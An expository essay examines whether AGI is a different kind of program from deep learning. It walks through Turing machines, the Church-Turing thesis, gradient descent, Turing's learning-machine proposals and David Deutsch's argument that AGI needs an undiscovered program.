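# Is AGI a different kind of program from today's machine learning?

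## What the claim says and the ideas behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical machine that could handle every kind of intellectual problem that people can, including new ones. The largest AI companies pursue it through deep learning, a technique in which a computer adjusts a great many numbers until a system scores well on some task. Others think this work is useful but does not lead to AGI. The physicist David Deutsch is the best-known advocate of that view. *Knowledge Creation and Its Risks*, a set of notes on one of his talks from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, states: "Qua computer program, AI is the opposite of AGI."

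Many people on both sides of this question accept that human-like intelligence consists in running a suitable program, whatever the hardware. We will call this the software premise. The difference claim is the further claim that AGI differs in kind from the systems that current machine learning produces. Whether the premise supports this claim depends on what "program" means, and the word has an exact meaning that dates from 1936.

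### Programs and universal machines

A program is a finite set of instructions that fixes what a machine does at each step. The British mathematician Alan Turing made the idea precise in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). A Turing machine is an imaginary device with an endless tape of cells, a scanner over one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. At each step it can write or erase a symbol and move one cell to the left or right. The symbol under the scanner and the machine's current state determine what it does.

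A very small Turing machine will serve as an example. Its tape holds a row of 1s followed by 0s, where a 0 stands for an empty cell. The machine starts in state A on the leftmost 1, and it has two instructions:

- In state A, on a 1: leave the 1, move right, remain in A.
- In state A, on a 0: write a 1, stay put, halt.

If the tape starts with 111, the scanner moves to the end of the row and adds a stroke, which leaves 1111. The machine only adds one to a number, and nobody can program it, because its two instructions are built in.

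Instructions can also be written as text. Each one can be written as five characters: the current state, the symbol read, the symbol written, the move (R for right, S for stay) and the next state (H for halt). The two instructions become A11RA and A01SH. A universal machine can take such a text on its own tape, beside the row of 1s, and follow it. It records the other machine's state and position, searches the text for the matching instruction, carries it out, updates the record and searches again. With A11RA A01SH on the tape, it adds one. If two characters are changed, so that the text is A10RA A00SH, the same universal machine erases the row of 1s, without any change to its own construction.

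Personal computers are universal machines except that their memory is finite, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains. This kind of generality has little to do with intelligence, since a laptop that runs only a calculator is still universal in Turing's sense. If the software premise is right, whatever sets a general intelligence apart is in the program.

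### What the Church-Turing thesis says about brains

The Church-Turing thesis, which the logician Alonzo Church and Turing reached independently, is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every "effective" method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines a method as effective if it consists of a finite number of exact instructions, produces its result in a finite number of steps, can in principle be carried out by a person with only paper and pencil, and requires no insight or ingenuity. Long division is an example. In 1936, a "computer" was a person who did sums for a living, and Turing was studying what such a person could work out by rote.

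The thesis therefore leaves open what brains do. It would still be true if a brain did something that no clerk could do by rote. People have often read more into it. The philosopher John Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, retells the reasoning that excited a generation of AI researchers: some Turing machine can carry out any given algorithm, and a universal machine can imitate any Turing machine, so suppose the brain is a universal machine. That supposition is a separate assumption, not part of the thesis. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, examined the most prominent arguments that use the thesis to conclude that the mind is computational, and judged them unsound. In his view, the claim that inner computations explain mental capacities is an empirical hypothesis that the thesis does not support.

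Getting from Turing's clerk to a brain requires a claim about physics. In 1985 Deutsch proposed that a suitable universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. He pointed out that an ordinary Turing machine cannot do this, because quantities in classical physics vary continuously while a Turing machine works in discrete steps. His candidate was a universal quantum computer. The philosophers Jack Copeland and Oron Shagrir have since framed a version that does not require perfect simulation, in which a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy.

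The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the truth of that version as an open question. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that a system obeying the three-dimensional wave equation can start from computable conditions and then behave in a way that violates the thesis, though nobody knows whether nature allows those starting conditions. Physical randomness, if it exists, may be another exception. These results and puzzles come from mathematical physics. They don't concern neurons, and they give no special reason to think that brains can't be simulated. Still, the claim that some program can do whatever a brain does is a plausible conjecture about physical law, which Turing did not prove.

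### The computational theory of mind

The computational theory of mind holds that the mind literally is a computing system, so the right computation would be thinking rather than a simulation of thinking. This is a reply to the objection, which a sceptic might raise, that a simulated brain would have no thoughts, just as a computer that simulates a rainstorm stays dry.

Hilary Putnam introduced a version of the theory, called machine functionalism, into philosophy in the 1960s. It defines a mental state by its role in a system's organisation. State A in the small machine above is a simple model of this, because it is defined entirely by what the machine does next when given a 1 or a 0. Similarly, pain would be the state that typically follows bodily damage and leads to wincing and a wish for relief. This definition does not mention nerve cells, so a Martian made of silicon could be in pain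 too.

Ned Block and Jerry Fodor objected in 1972 that a machine of this sort has only finitely many states, whereas a person can in principle think indefinitely many thoughts. They added that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. If each thought is a single state without parts, this connection is unexplained. From 1975 onwards, Fodor developed a theory that locates thoughts in the symbols the machine works on. On this theory, people think in an inner language, "Mentalese", whose words combine into sentences, and mental processes transform those sentences by mechanical rules. Someone who has the inner words JOHN, LOVES and MARY, and can combine them, can form both thoughts.

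Fodor maintained that theories of this type were "the only game in town". That became harder to defend in the 1980s, when psychologists began to model the mind with neural networks, which have no obvious sentences in them. *Computational Theory of Mind* (Colombo, 2026) describes the present theory as a cluster of positions whose defenders disagree about what kinds of computation explain the mind. It is the main paradigm in cognitive science, but it has persistent critics. Some object that one could describe a wall or a bucket of water as computing, which would make the theory empty. Others deny that computation can account for common sense, creativity or consciousness. All of these disputes also apply to the software premise.

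### Three senses of "the mind is a program"

On one reading, the sentence says that the mind's behaviour is computable, which means that some program would respond to every situation as the mind does. The physical conjecture discussed above would imply this, but it would imply the same of kidneys and thunderstorms. The behaviour of any neural network that runs on a digital computer is also trivially computable, so computability cannot be what separates AGI from deep learning.

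A much more specific reading is that the mind runs stored symbolic instructions, as a universal machine does when it reads A11RA off its tape. Defenders of the computational theory usually do not hold this view, though critics of the theory often attack it. David Chalmers has noted that a system can compute without being programmable. The two-instruction machine that adds one is an example. Even Fodor's theory requires only that the mind store sentences of Mentalese, and the rules that operate on them could be built in.

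"Program" can also mean a compact method, as opposed to a lookup table, which stores an answer for each input. A lookup table for adding whole numbers from 0 to 999 needs a million entries, one for each ordered pair. The method children learn at school needs only the hundred sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length. The table and the method give the same answers to the million questions the table covers, so their answers differ only on questions outside it, such as 1,000 + 1, which the table can't answer.

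*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) illustrates the same contrast with a puzzle. Two opposite corners, both red, are removed from a checkerboard, and the question is whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. A computer could try arrangements one by one, although there are more than 12 million ways to cover even the full board. Alternatively, one can notice that each domino covers one red square and one black square, while the board now has 30 red squares and 32 black ones, so no covering exists. The colour argument also applies to larger boards, whereas the brute-force search has to start again for each.

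Herbert Roitblat, who believes that current methods cannot lead to AGI, concludes from cases like this that a correct answer on a test does not show how an AI system reached it. He is right about single answers and about any fixed list of them. An examiner can learn more by varying the questions or looking inside the system.

### How deep learning works

A neural network consists of simple units, called nodes, and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal passing along it. A node adds up the signals that reach it and passes on some function of the total. Deep networks have several layers of nodes, sometimes hundreds, between the input and the output.

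To train a network, engineers choose an objective, which is a formula that scores the network's outputs. For a language model, the formula may measure how well the model fills in missing text. The engineers then apply gradient descent, which calculates how much a slight increase in each weight would improve or worsen the score. It shifts every weight a little in the direction that improves the score, then repeats the process.

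The arithmetic is easy to follow for a network with one weight, *w*, whose output is *w* times its input. Suppose that the input is 2, the desired output is 10, and *w* starts at 3. The output is 6, which is 4 too low. Let the objective be the squared error, which should be as small as possible:

(2*w* − 10)² = (6 − 10)² = 16

The slope of this error with respect to *w* is 2 × 2 × (2*w* − 10), or −16. The minus sign means that a larger *w* would make the error smaller. The rule for the update is:

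new *w* = old *w* − (step size × slope)

With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 3 + 0.8 = 3.8. The output rises to 7.6 and the squared error falls from 16 to 5.76. The next round raises *w* to 4.28, and further rounds bring it arbitrarily close to 5. In a network with many layers, an algorithm called backpropagation finds the slopes for all the weights, but the update has the same form.

The training process is the cycle of comparing, finding slopes and adjusting just described. The learned program is the procedure that the trained network carries out, as fixed by its weights. In this example the learned program is "multiply by five". The number five does not appear in the update rule, and the engineer did not have to know it. But the network's design only allowed it to multiply by some number, so no amount of training could have made it add five to every input. A network with billions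 of weights can carry out a far wider range of procedures, and its engineers generally do not know which of them training has produced.

Descriptions of deep learning often fit either the training process or the trained network but get applied to both. Roitblat lists seventeen contributions that people make to a generative AI model, from the training data and the number of layers to the prompt, and only one that the machine makes: "Parameter adjustments through gradient descent". That is a fair description of training, but it doesn't explain what a network does once its parameters have their final values, just as the update rule above doesn't contain the five times table. Nothing in the idea of a program requires a person to write it either, and Turing himself proposed machines that would learn.

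### Narrow and general systems

A narrow system is competent at one task or a fixed family of tasks. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, gives the example of AlphaGo, which played the board game Go at championship level and did little else. A general system should handle any reasonable problem someone gives it. Language models fit neither category well, since they will attempt almost anything. At the start of 2025, Marcus suggested calling them "broad, shallow intelligence", arguing that the models of that time made elementary mistakes and did not check their own work.

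There is no agreed definition of AGI. Marcus requires flexibility and generality, with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's. The AI researcher François Chollet has proposed a practical criterion: AGI will have arrived when it is no longer easy to find problems that ordinary people can solve without training but AI models cannot. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, restricts this criterion to cognitive problems. Ben Goertzel, who like Legg helped to establish the term, emphasises a human-like ability to generalise from experience to very different situations. Roitblat wants a system that can also frame its own problems, which he considers the hard part.

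These differences affect the difference claim. Chollet's criterion concerns what a system can do, so a deep-learning system could meet it by any method. Deutsch's conception concerns whether a system chooses its own aims. Responding to a test for AGI proposed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he says that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations" (The Decoder, *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*). If AGI means a system that chooses its own aims, and deep learning means the pursuit of aims that engineers choose, the difference claim is nearly true by definition and tells us very little about what trained networks could become. The claim is worth arguing about only if it means that training could not produce a program with the abilities in question.

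### The argument in steps

Put in that form, the argument runs as follows:

1. Whatever a brain does, some program can do.
2. General intelligence consists in running one particular kind of program.
3. Deep learning only optimises a given objective.
4. Optimising a given objective cannot produce a program of that kind.

Therefore AGI differs in kind from the systems that deep learning makes.

Step 1, the physical conjecture, concerns only computable behaviour. Deutsch uses it in a 2012 essay, available on the Oxford Martin School's website, to argue that AGI must be possible. Opponents of the difference claim can accept this step too. If a program can do what a brain does, that is encouraging for anyone trying to build one, whatever their method.

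Step 2 adds a substantial claim. Many different programs could produce the same behaviour over a human lifetime, including, in principle, an enormous lookup table. Anyone who says that general intelligence is one kind of program among these is making a claim about how the behaviour is produced, and is using "program" to mean a compact method. Deutsch makes such a claim in the same essay, *Creative blocks*, where he calls the distinguishing feature of human brains "qualitatively different from all other functionalities". The computability of brains does not establish this claim, so it needs a separate argument.

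Step 3 is accurate about the training process, which only optimises a score, but the word "only" is easily misapplied to the trained network. It does not follow that the network only optimises a score too. Once training is over, the one-weight network multiplies its input by five and no longer reduces any error.

The conclusion depends on step 4, the claim that optimisation cannot produce the right kind of program, but step 4 does not follow from steps 1 and 2. Under those steps, a certain program exists and is special, but how it could come about is left open. Both steps could be true and step 4 false if some setting of a large network's weights amounts to the special program and a well-chosen objective leads gradient descent to it. All three could be true if training always settles on a patchwork of shortcuts that scores well without amounting to that program. The theory of computation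 does not determine which of these is the case.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that theorists have shown how to carry out Turing-style computation in certain neural networks. Some networks can therefore contain a program, so a defender of step 4 can't simply argue that networks are the wrong sort of thing to contain one. If there is an obstacle, it must lie in what training finds.

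One further premise that would close the gap is Deutsch's claim, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), that an AGI has "no specifiable functionality", meaning that no fixed test defines a correct output for it, so there is nothing to train it towards. He concludes that the technique of setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it "will have to be dropped". This is a serious consideration, but it assumes that an objective can produce only what it describes. The engineer in the example above specified an output of 10 for an input of 2 and got a rule that covers every other number as well. The two sides dispute whether something as open-ended as human thought could come about in this way, as a by-product of training for something else. Roitblat's premise is instead that people do the difficult part when they turn an open problem into a well-structured one with a clear measure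 of success, and that a system given only well-structured problems will not learn to structure open ones itself. This is a prediction about what trained systems will fail to do. Both premises may be correct, but neither is part of the software premise. Assessing them requires finding out what particular trained systems compute and how far their abilities extend beyond their training objectives.

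## Turing's proposals for machines that learn

Turing thought that writing an intelligent program by hand would take far too long. He proposed building a simple machine and teaching it. He first made this proposal in "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, and made it again in a much better-known paper of 1950. The report was not published until 1968, and the researchers who developed neural networks in the 1950s did not know of it. In *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, Copeland and Proudfoot (1996) write that Turing was probably the first person to consider computing with simple, neuron-like units connected largely at random.

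### Unorganised machines

An "unorganised machine", in Turing's phrase, is one that has no particular job until a trainer gives it one. He described three types.

The A-type is a network of units, each in state 0 or state 1. Every unit has two inputs, which come from units picked at random. A central clock sends out pulses, and at each pulse every unit takes a new state by this rule:

new state = 1 − (first input × second input)

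A unit therefore goes to 0 if both its inputs were 1, and to 1 otherwise. Engineers call this operation NAND, short for "not and". Circuits built only from NAND units can carry out any operation of true-or-false logic, so what an A-type does depends on how its units happen to be connected.

For the B-type, Turing added a switch to every connection. In one position, the switch reverses the signal, turning 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. In the other, it sends a constant 1, which in effect cuts the connection because the receiving unit's new state depends only on its other input. A trainer organises the machine by setting the switches from outside, which Turing called "appropriate interference, mimicking education".

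Turing claimed that a B-type with enough units could do any job, and could even become a universal machine with a limited store. Copeland and Proudfoot point out that this is false of the machine as he defined it. If both of a unit's switches reverse their signals, its new state is 1 whenever either original signal was 1. With one connection cut, the unit copies the other signal, and with both cut it stays at 0. Turning on an extra input therefore never turns an output off, as it must to compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 only when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Copeland and Proudfoot propose putting two switches in a row on each connection. Compucology's *Copeland and Proudfoot miss the mark* defends a different repair and reports working networks trained with a genetic algorithm, a procedure that varies candidate designs and keeps the best.

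Turing had no training algorithm for the B-type. He planned to simulate such machines on a computer, program in some "teaching policies", let the program run, and check on it from time to time. But in 1948 the only electronic computer that could store its own program was a tiny pilot machine at Manchester, and by the time he had a more powerful one, his interest had moved to biological growth. Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark ran the first computer simulation of a small neural network at MIT in 1954, the year Turing died.

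### Training by pleasure and pain

The P-type is a modified Turing machine rather than a network. It has no tape, most of its table of instructions is blank, and it has two extra input lines, one for "pleasure" and one for "pain". In each state, the machine performs a fixed action and then looks up an entry, 0 or 1, that determines its next state. If the entry is blank, the machine fills it with a random digit and marks the digit as tentative. A pain signal erases all tentative entries, and a pleasure signal makes them permanent.

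Copeland and Proudfoot give a simplified version of Turing's own example, with five states and two actions, A and B. The number of the next state is the remainder when twice the number of the present state, plus the entry, is divided by 5.

| State | Action | Entry | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | blank | not yet fixed |
| 2 | B | 0, permanent | 4 |
| 3 | B | 1, tentative | 2 |
| 4 | A | blank | not yet fixed |
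| 5 | B | 1, permanent | 1 |

Suppose the machine starts in state 2. It performs B, moves to state 4, performs A and generates a random digit for the blank. If the digit is 0, the next state is 3 (the remainder of 8), which leads back to 2, and the machine repeats B, A, B. If the digit is 1, the next state is 4 again (the remainder of 9), and the machine repeats A.

A trainer who wants the first pattern gives pleasure when it appears, which fixes the entries for states 3 and 4. If the machine gets stuck on A, the trainer gives pain, which blanks the entry for state 4 so that the machine generates another digit. But the pain also erases the useful entry for state 3, because it doesn't indicate which entry was at fault.

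Turing tried this on paper, with a person following the machine's rules. After giving a P-type an external memory, he organised it into a universal machine, but the work required considerable intelligence from the trainer, and he called the method "perhaps a little disappointing". According to Proudfoot (2017), in *Child machines*, the method included running the machine with the pain signal continuously on, and the machine learnt very slowly. The experiment is evidence that pleasure and pain signals can complete a very general program, but weak evidence that they can do so without a trainer who already understands the program.

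### The child machine

Turing's 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, contains a practical argument for teaching a machine. He reported that estimates of the brain's storage capacity ran from ten billion binary digits to a million billion. He favored the lower figures, and said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than one billion digits, or about 125 megabytes, to hold a convincing conversation. The Manchester computer could store about 165,000, though he thought ten million was already practicable. He was not worried about speed, because some parts of existing machines worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

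The remaining problem was writing the program. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they never threw anything away. They would produce roughly a billion digits, which matched his estimate of the storage needed. He concluded that a faster method seemed desirable.

Turing proposed imitating a child's mind instead of an adult's. He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If so, programmers could write the initial program fairly easily, and teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

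Turing expected that nobody would get the initial program right the first time, so an experimenter would have to build one child machine, see how well it learnt, alter it and try again. He compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, the alterations to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped this would go faster than evolution, since an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it.

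Turing proposed teaching the machine partly through rewards and punishments. A reward would make the events that led to it more likely to happen again, and a punishment would make them less likely. He noted that if a teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. Each signal answers at most one yes-or-no question, and it can take five such answers to identify a single letter of the alphabet. In Turing's example, a child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" this way, with a blow for every "no", would be hit many times.

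Turing also wanted "unemotional" channels of communication. The teacher could use rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey orders in a symbolic language, and then do most of the teaching through those orders. He left open whether the child machine should start out as simple as possible or with a complete system of logical inference built in. In the second case, its memory would consist largely of definitions and propositions, each labelled with a status such as established fact, conjecture, proved theorem or statement by an authority.

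He illustrated this with homework. The teacher says "Do your homework now", and the machine records as a fact that the teacher has said so. It already contains the proposition that everything the teacher says is true. From these two it derives the command to do its homework, and it is built to carry out any command it classes as an established fact. Other commands would govern the reasoning itself, such as one to avoid a method when another has proved quicker. Logic permits a great many steps at any point, and Turing thought that the choice among them separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one. Some of these commands might come from an authority, and the machine might produce others by generalising from experience.

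### Comparison with a modern network

Turing noticed that a learning machine sounds paradoxical, because rules that describe how a machine will react whatever happens to it should not change. He answered that learning changes only less fundamental rules, which have "only an ephemeral validity". He compared the fixed rules to the United States Constitution, which stays in force while ordinary laws change. Modern networks have the same two levels. Gradient descent adjusts the weights by a fixed rule, and the learned program changes as the weights do.

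He also expected a teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the machine, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. In a later talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing imagined a schoolmaster teaching the machine, while a mechanic was allowed only to keep it in running order and, after a suspected fault, return it to an earlier state so that the schoolmaster could repeat the lessons. Engineers who train large networks similarly save copies of the weights to go back to, and they generally can't say what procedure the weights carry out.

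Turing's proposals are less like today's machine learning in how the learning proceeds. He described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and illustrated two ways of searching with the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can try 51, 52 and so on, or try numbers at random, until one reaches 81. For learning he preferred the random method, because many different solutions would probably be satisfactory. Gradient descent instead calculates which direction of change will improve the score. It also needs quantities that can change by small amounts, and a switch with two positions can't change that way. Copeland and Proudfoot regard adjustable weights, or some equivalent device, as the key to the training algorithms that later succeeded, and find no sign that Turing considered them.

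Turing's child machine with built-in logic also differs from a language model in how it handles symbolic instructions. It would learn from an order by adding a proposition to its store. A language model can also follow orders in words, but training gave it that ability by adjusting its weights to examples, and an order that a user types in normally leaves the weights unchanged. Its engineers do not build in a list of propositions with a status for each. Turing was equally willing to try a version of the child machine with hardly anything built in, and this contrast does not apply to that version.

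Turing also thought of education as much more social than most machine learning is. In the 1948 report he argued that a person isolated from other people develops no intellectual power, and that people go on learning from one another throughout their lives. He suggested that a wolf that acquired a human cortex by mutation would probably gain no advantage, because nobody would organise the cortex. In *Turing and the Integration of Human and Machine Intelligence*, Sterrett emphasises that Turing saw the search for new techniques as the work of the human community as a whole.

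Language models learn from text by a vast number of people, which goes some way towards this. But Turing thought that education required two-way communication between teacher and pupil, and engineers usually fix a model's weights before the public uses it, though they do not have to. Sterrett discusses NELL, a program launched in 2010 that learned continuously from web pages while people gave it guidance and feedback.

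### The imitation game

The same 1950 paper introduced the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to determine which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

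One can read the imitation game as a test of whether a machine thinks. Turing used the words "test" and "criterion", and he predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He admitted that a machine might do badly because it thinks very differently from a person, so failure would prove little, but he thought success should count.

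One can also read the game as an argument against people who believed that machines could never think. The longest part of the paper consists of Turing's replies to nine objections, and he admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature". The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, for example, had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing answered that by this standard nobody could know that another person thinks either. In practice, people judge one another by conversation, and examiners use oral examinations to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". On this reading, Turing uses the game to demand that machines be judged by the same standard as people, and his argument would have force even if no machine ever played well.

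The text supports both readings, and under either one it doesn't matter where the machine's program came from. The interrogator would ask the same questions of a program written by hand and one developed through teaching. Turing did exclude the simplest trick, a recording of a sonnet with a switch to turn it on, because he thought a machine would need more than that to discuss the poem at length.

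### Whether Turing set general intelligence apart

Turing accepted that machine intelligence is a matter of software, at least for the behaviour that the imitation game tests. Because digital computers are universal, he could reduce his question to whether one particular computer, with enough storage and speed and a suitable program, could play the game well. He described the remaining problem as "mainly one of programming" and proposed to solve it by teaching the machine. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he wrote that education was in practice essential to producing a reasonably intelligent machine in a reasonably short time.

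Turing took the same view of people. According to Proudfoot, he hypothesised that an infant's cortex is an unorganised machine, which training turns into a universal machine "or something like it". He thought a machine had to acquire initiative as well as discipline, and he expected initiative to develop during its education, as the machine began to modify its own instructions. Turing's version of the premise therefore does not separate general intelligence from trained systems, because a general intelligence gets its program through training.

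Turing can't be counted as a supporter of deep learning. He thought that rewards and punishments could be at most a part of teaching, and his own experiments achieved little. But he also said that the search could be for behaviour that satisfies the teacher "or some other criterion", and a numerical objective is a criterion. The argument that AGI is a different kind of program from today's machine learning requires that optimisation cannot produce the right program, and nothing in these texts supports that claim. Deutsch starts from the same premise as Turing but rejects reward and punishment altogether as a way to AGI, so his reasons must come from somewhere other than Turing's account of machines.

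## David Deutsch's argument that AGI is an undiscovered program

Deutsch's reasons come mostly from the philosophy of science. He is an Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computation, and he follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories are guesses which evidence can test but cannot supply. He has developed his argument about AGI over four decades, in a physics paper of 1985, the book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), essays of 2012 and 2019, and several interviews. Put together, it has five steps:

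1. A universal computer can simulate any physical object, including a brain. Brains and computers are therefore equal as hardware, and what sets people apart is their program.
2. This program gives people explanatory universality, which means the ability to create an explanation of anything that has one.
3. New explanations come only from conjecture and criticism, that is, from guessing and then looking for faults in the guesses.
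4. A program that works this way has no specifiable functionality. Nobody can say in advance which outputs would be correct.
5. Programmers who want an AGI must therefore give up training programs to meet testable objectives.

In *The beginning of infinity*, a September 2025 interview from the AI company Sana, Deutsch told Sana's founder and a co-president of Spotify that the brain, the chess engine and the language model are "all the same" as hardware. He said they differ in their programs, and that there is "one kind of program that we don't understand even in principle", which is AGI.

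### Universal hardware

Step 1 of the argument is the principle, proposed in Deutsch's *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Deutsch calls a simulation perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish the computer from the system.

He compared this principle to the third law of thermodynamics, which states that no finite process can cool an object to absolute zero. No thermometer could refute that law directly, because no measurement can distinguish absolute zero from a temperature very slightly above it. Similarly, if someone found an object that seemed impossible to simulate, no experiment could rule out all the infinitely many programs that might simulate it. Physicists have to test such principles indirectly, by checking whether theories that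 have passed experimental tests agree with them.

In 1985 Deutsch argued that quantum theory is compatible with the principle. In 2012 he made the stronger claim that he had proved the universality of computation in the 1980s. In the Sana interview he adds a simpler argument. People can carry out the steps of a universal Turing machine by mental arithmetic, so they have at least that much computing power, and they can't have more because no model of computation is more powerful. It is hard to deny that people have at least that much power, if they have enough paper. The claim that they can't have more restates the physical principle, which applies to brains only because it applies to every physical system.

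### From computing anything to explaining anything

A machine can be computationally universal and explain nothing, like a laptop that runs only a calculator. Step 2 therefore does not follow from step 1, and Deutsch doesn't quite claim that it does. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he guesses that every thinking machine would be a general-purpose explainer.

Deutsch argues that human explanation has unlimited reach. He is replying to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that people can make up for a shortage of speed or memory with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If there were a limit that no machine could remove, part of the world would be inexplicable, and he thinks believing this is no better than believing in the supernatural.

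This leaves out the possibility that something might have an explanation that other minds can grasp and human minds can't. In the 2019 essay, Deutsch argues that any universal computer can emulate any other, so human brains can think whatever an AGI can, given enough time and memory. But emulating a thinker is different from understanding its thoughts. A clerk with unlimited paper could work through an alien physicist's program one instruction at a time and eventually write down the alien's theory without understanding any of it. Deutsch's argument also requires that the clerk could always learn what the symbols mean. That may be true, but it depends on the clerk's own program, and no theorem about computers establishes it.

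In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cited a survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of Americans could not do basic tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip, and asked whether these people could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that a deficit this common must be in software. He said that, except for those with brain damage, these people lack certain knowledge and perhaps the wish to acquire it. He mentioned relatives who had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. He also guessed that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could make the necessary changes to its neurons, though he thought trying would be highly immoral.

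This answer preserves the claim that people are universal explainers, but it also makes failure at a task weak evidence that an ability is missing. If an adult who can't total a deposit slip may still be a universal explainer whose existing software isn't ready for the task, then a language model's mistakes don't show that it lacks universality either. Deutsch therefore has to distinguish people from language models by something other than their mistakes.

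Deutsch also does not count novel behaviour alone as creativity. Patel described a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps on a door handle without ever having seen another cat do so, and suggested that it had made a conjecture and tested it. Deutsch disagreed, replying that a wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest also meets a pattern of trees that no wolf has seen before. It copes because its genes contain a very sophisticated program for turning new inputs into suitable behaviour, and another wolf with that program would do the same in the same circumstances. He contrasted this with telling a scary campfire story about a wolf, which needs much less sophisticated programming but is creative in the same way as forming an explanation. Language models can now write such stories, so Deutsch must either call the models creative or hold that a system can produce stories without creativity.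 He holds that it can.

### Where explanations come from

Step 3 is Popper's theory of knowledge, which Deutsch applies to everyday learning as well as to science. For example, someone learning to make a fire might watch an elder cut a groove in some wood and put dry kindling in it. To copy this in new conditions, the watcher has to guess what each action is for, because the movements don't reveal their purpose. Most guesses are wrong at first, so the watcher also needs a way to correct them. Deutsch thinks children learn language the same way. In his view, statistical updating can't do this, because at best it chooses among existing guesses.

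When Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files III*, put to Deutsch the view that a new idea is just a recombination of old ones, Deutsch objected only to the word "just". The design of a pterodactyl was not present in the DNA of its flightless ancestors, even though evolution reached it through small changes. If every idea were only a mixture of earlier ideas, he said, a skyscraper would contain nothing new since our ancestors banged rocks together.

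Deutsch also told Naval that human thought can cross gaps that evolution can't. Every intermediate animal between a walking ancestor and a flying descendant had to survive, but an aeronautical engineer who thinks of making wings out of paper can reject the idea without building aeroplanes that crash.

Gradient descent, like evolution, moves by small changes and tends to keep those that improve a score. But this need not limit the learned program, just as an evolved brain can have a sudden idea even though genes change slowly.

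### The chess example

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch illustrates the last two steps with chess. Any position has a finite tree of possible continuations, and an engine's task is to find a branch that leads to checkmate or, failing that, to a draw. The tree is far too big to search completely. Since Turing's first design in 1948, programmers have improved engines by confining the search more and more narrowly to branches likely to reach the goal. The engine also evaluates these branches by that goal.

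Suppose a chess engine can choose between a move that leads to a dull but certain win and a beautiful sacrifice that leads to a draw. If it counts a win as 1 and a draw as ½, it will always choose the win. If a programmer adds a point for beauty, the sacrifice will be worth 1½, and the engine will always choose that instead. Its goal will be different but still fixed. A person can change goals in the middle of the game. Deutsch says that an AGI could do this too, and could also invent a new game or refuse to play. A chess engine can't consider such ideas because its designers excluded them, and he thinks this exclusion is what enables it to play chess.

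The example is convincing for chess engines, which use their goal at every move. It applies less well to a language model, which doesn't use its training objective after training. If a user asks for the most interesting move in a position, or for the rules of a new game, the model will attempt an answer, and it can also produce a refusal. Deutsch wrote that all the effort that had ever increased AIs' capabilities had gone into narrowing their range of potential "thoughts". This describes chess programming well but is hard to reconcile with systems that will attempt almost any task.

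Deutsch could answer that in these cases the user chose the goal and the model only pursued it, whereas people choose their own motivations. But that would change the argument, because the chess example was supposed to show that the system can't think of the interesting move, not that its aims come from someone else.

### Outputs that nobody can specify

The 2012 essay *Creative blocks* contains a more general argument for step 4. Readers of the forum LessWrong quoted and debated the essay in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. A program that converts temperatures is easy to specify, because each Celsius value has one correct Fahrenheit value. But a specification for a program that produces a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen substance physicists infer from its gravity, can't list the acceptable explanations. Whoever wrote the list would already have thought of them, so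 they wouldn't be new.

One reader replied that nobody needs a list, because a program could generate hypotheses at random, work out their consequences and check them against the data. Another objected that this would be hopelessly slow, like a Go program that considers every possible sequence of moves. The objection is correct about speed, but it doesn't refute the first reader's logical point that a specification can consist of a test for the answer. For example, anyone can ask for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 without knowing that they are 89 and 97.

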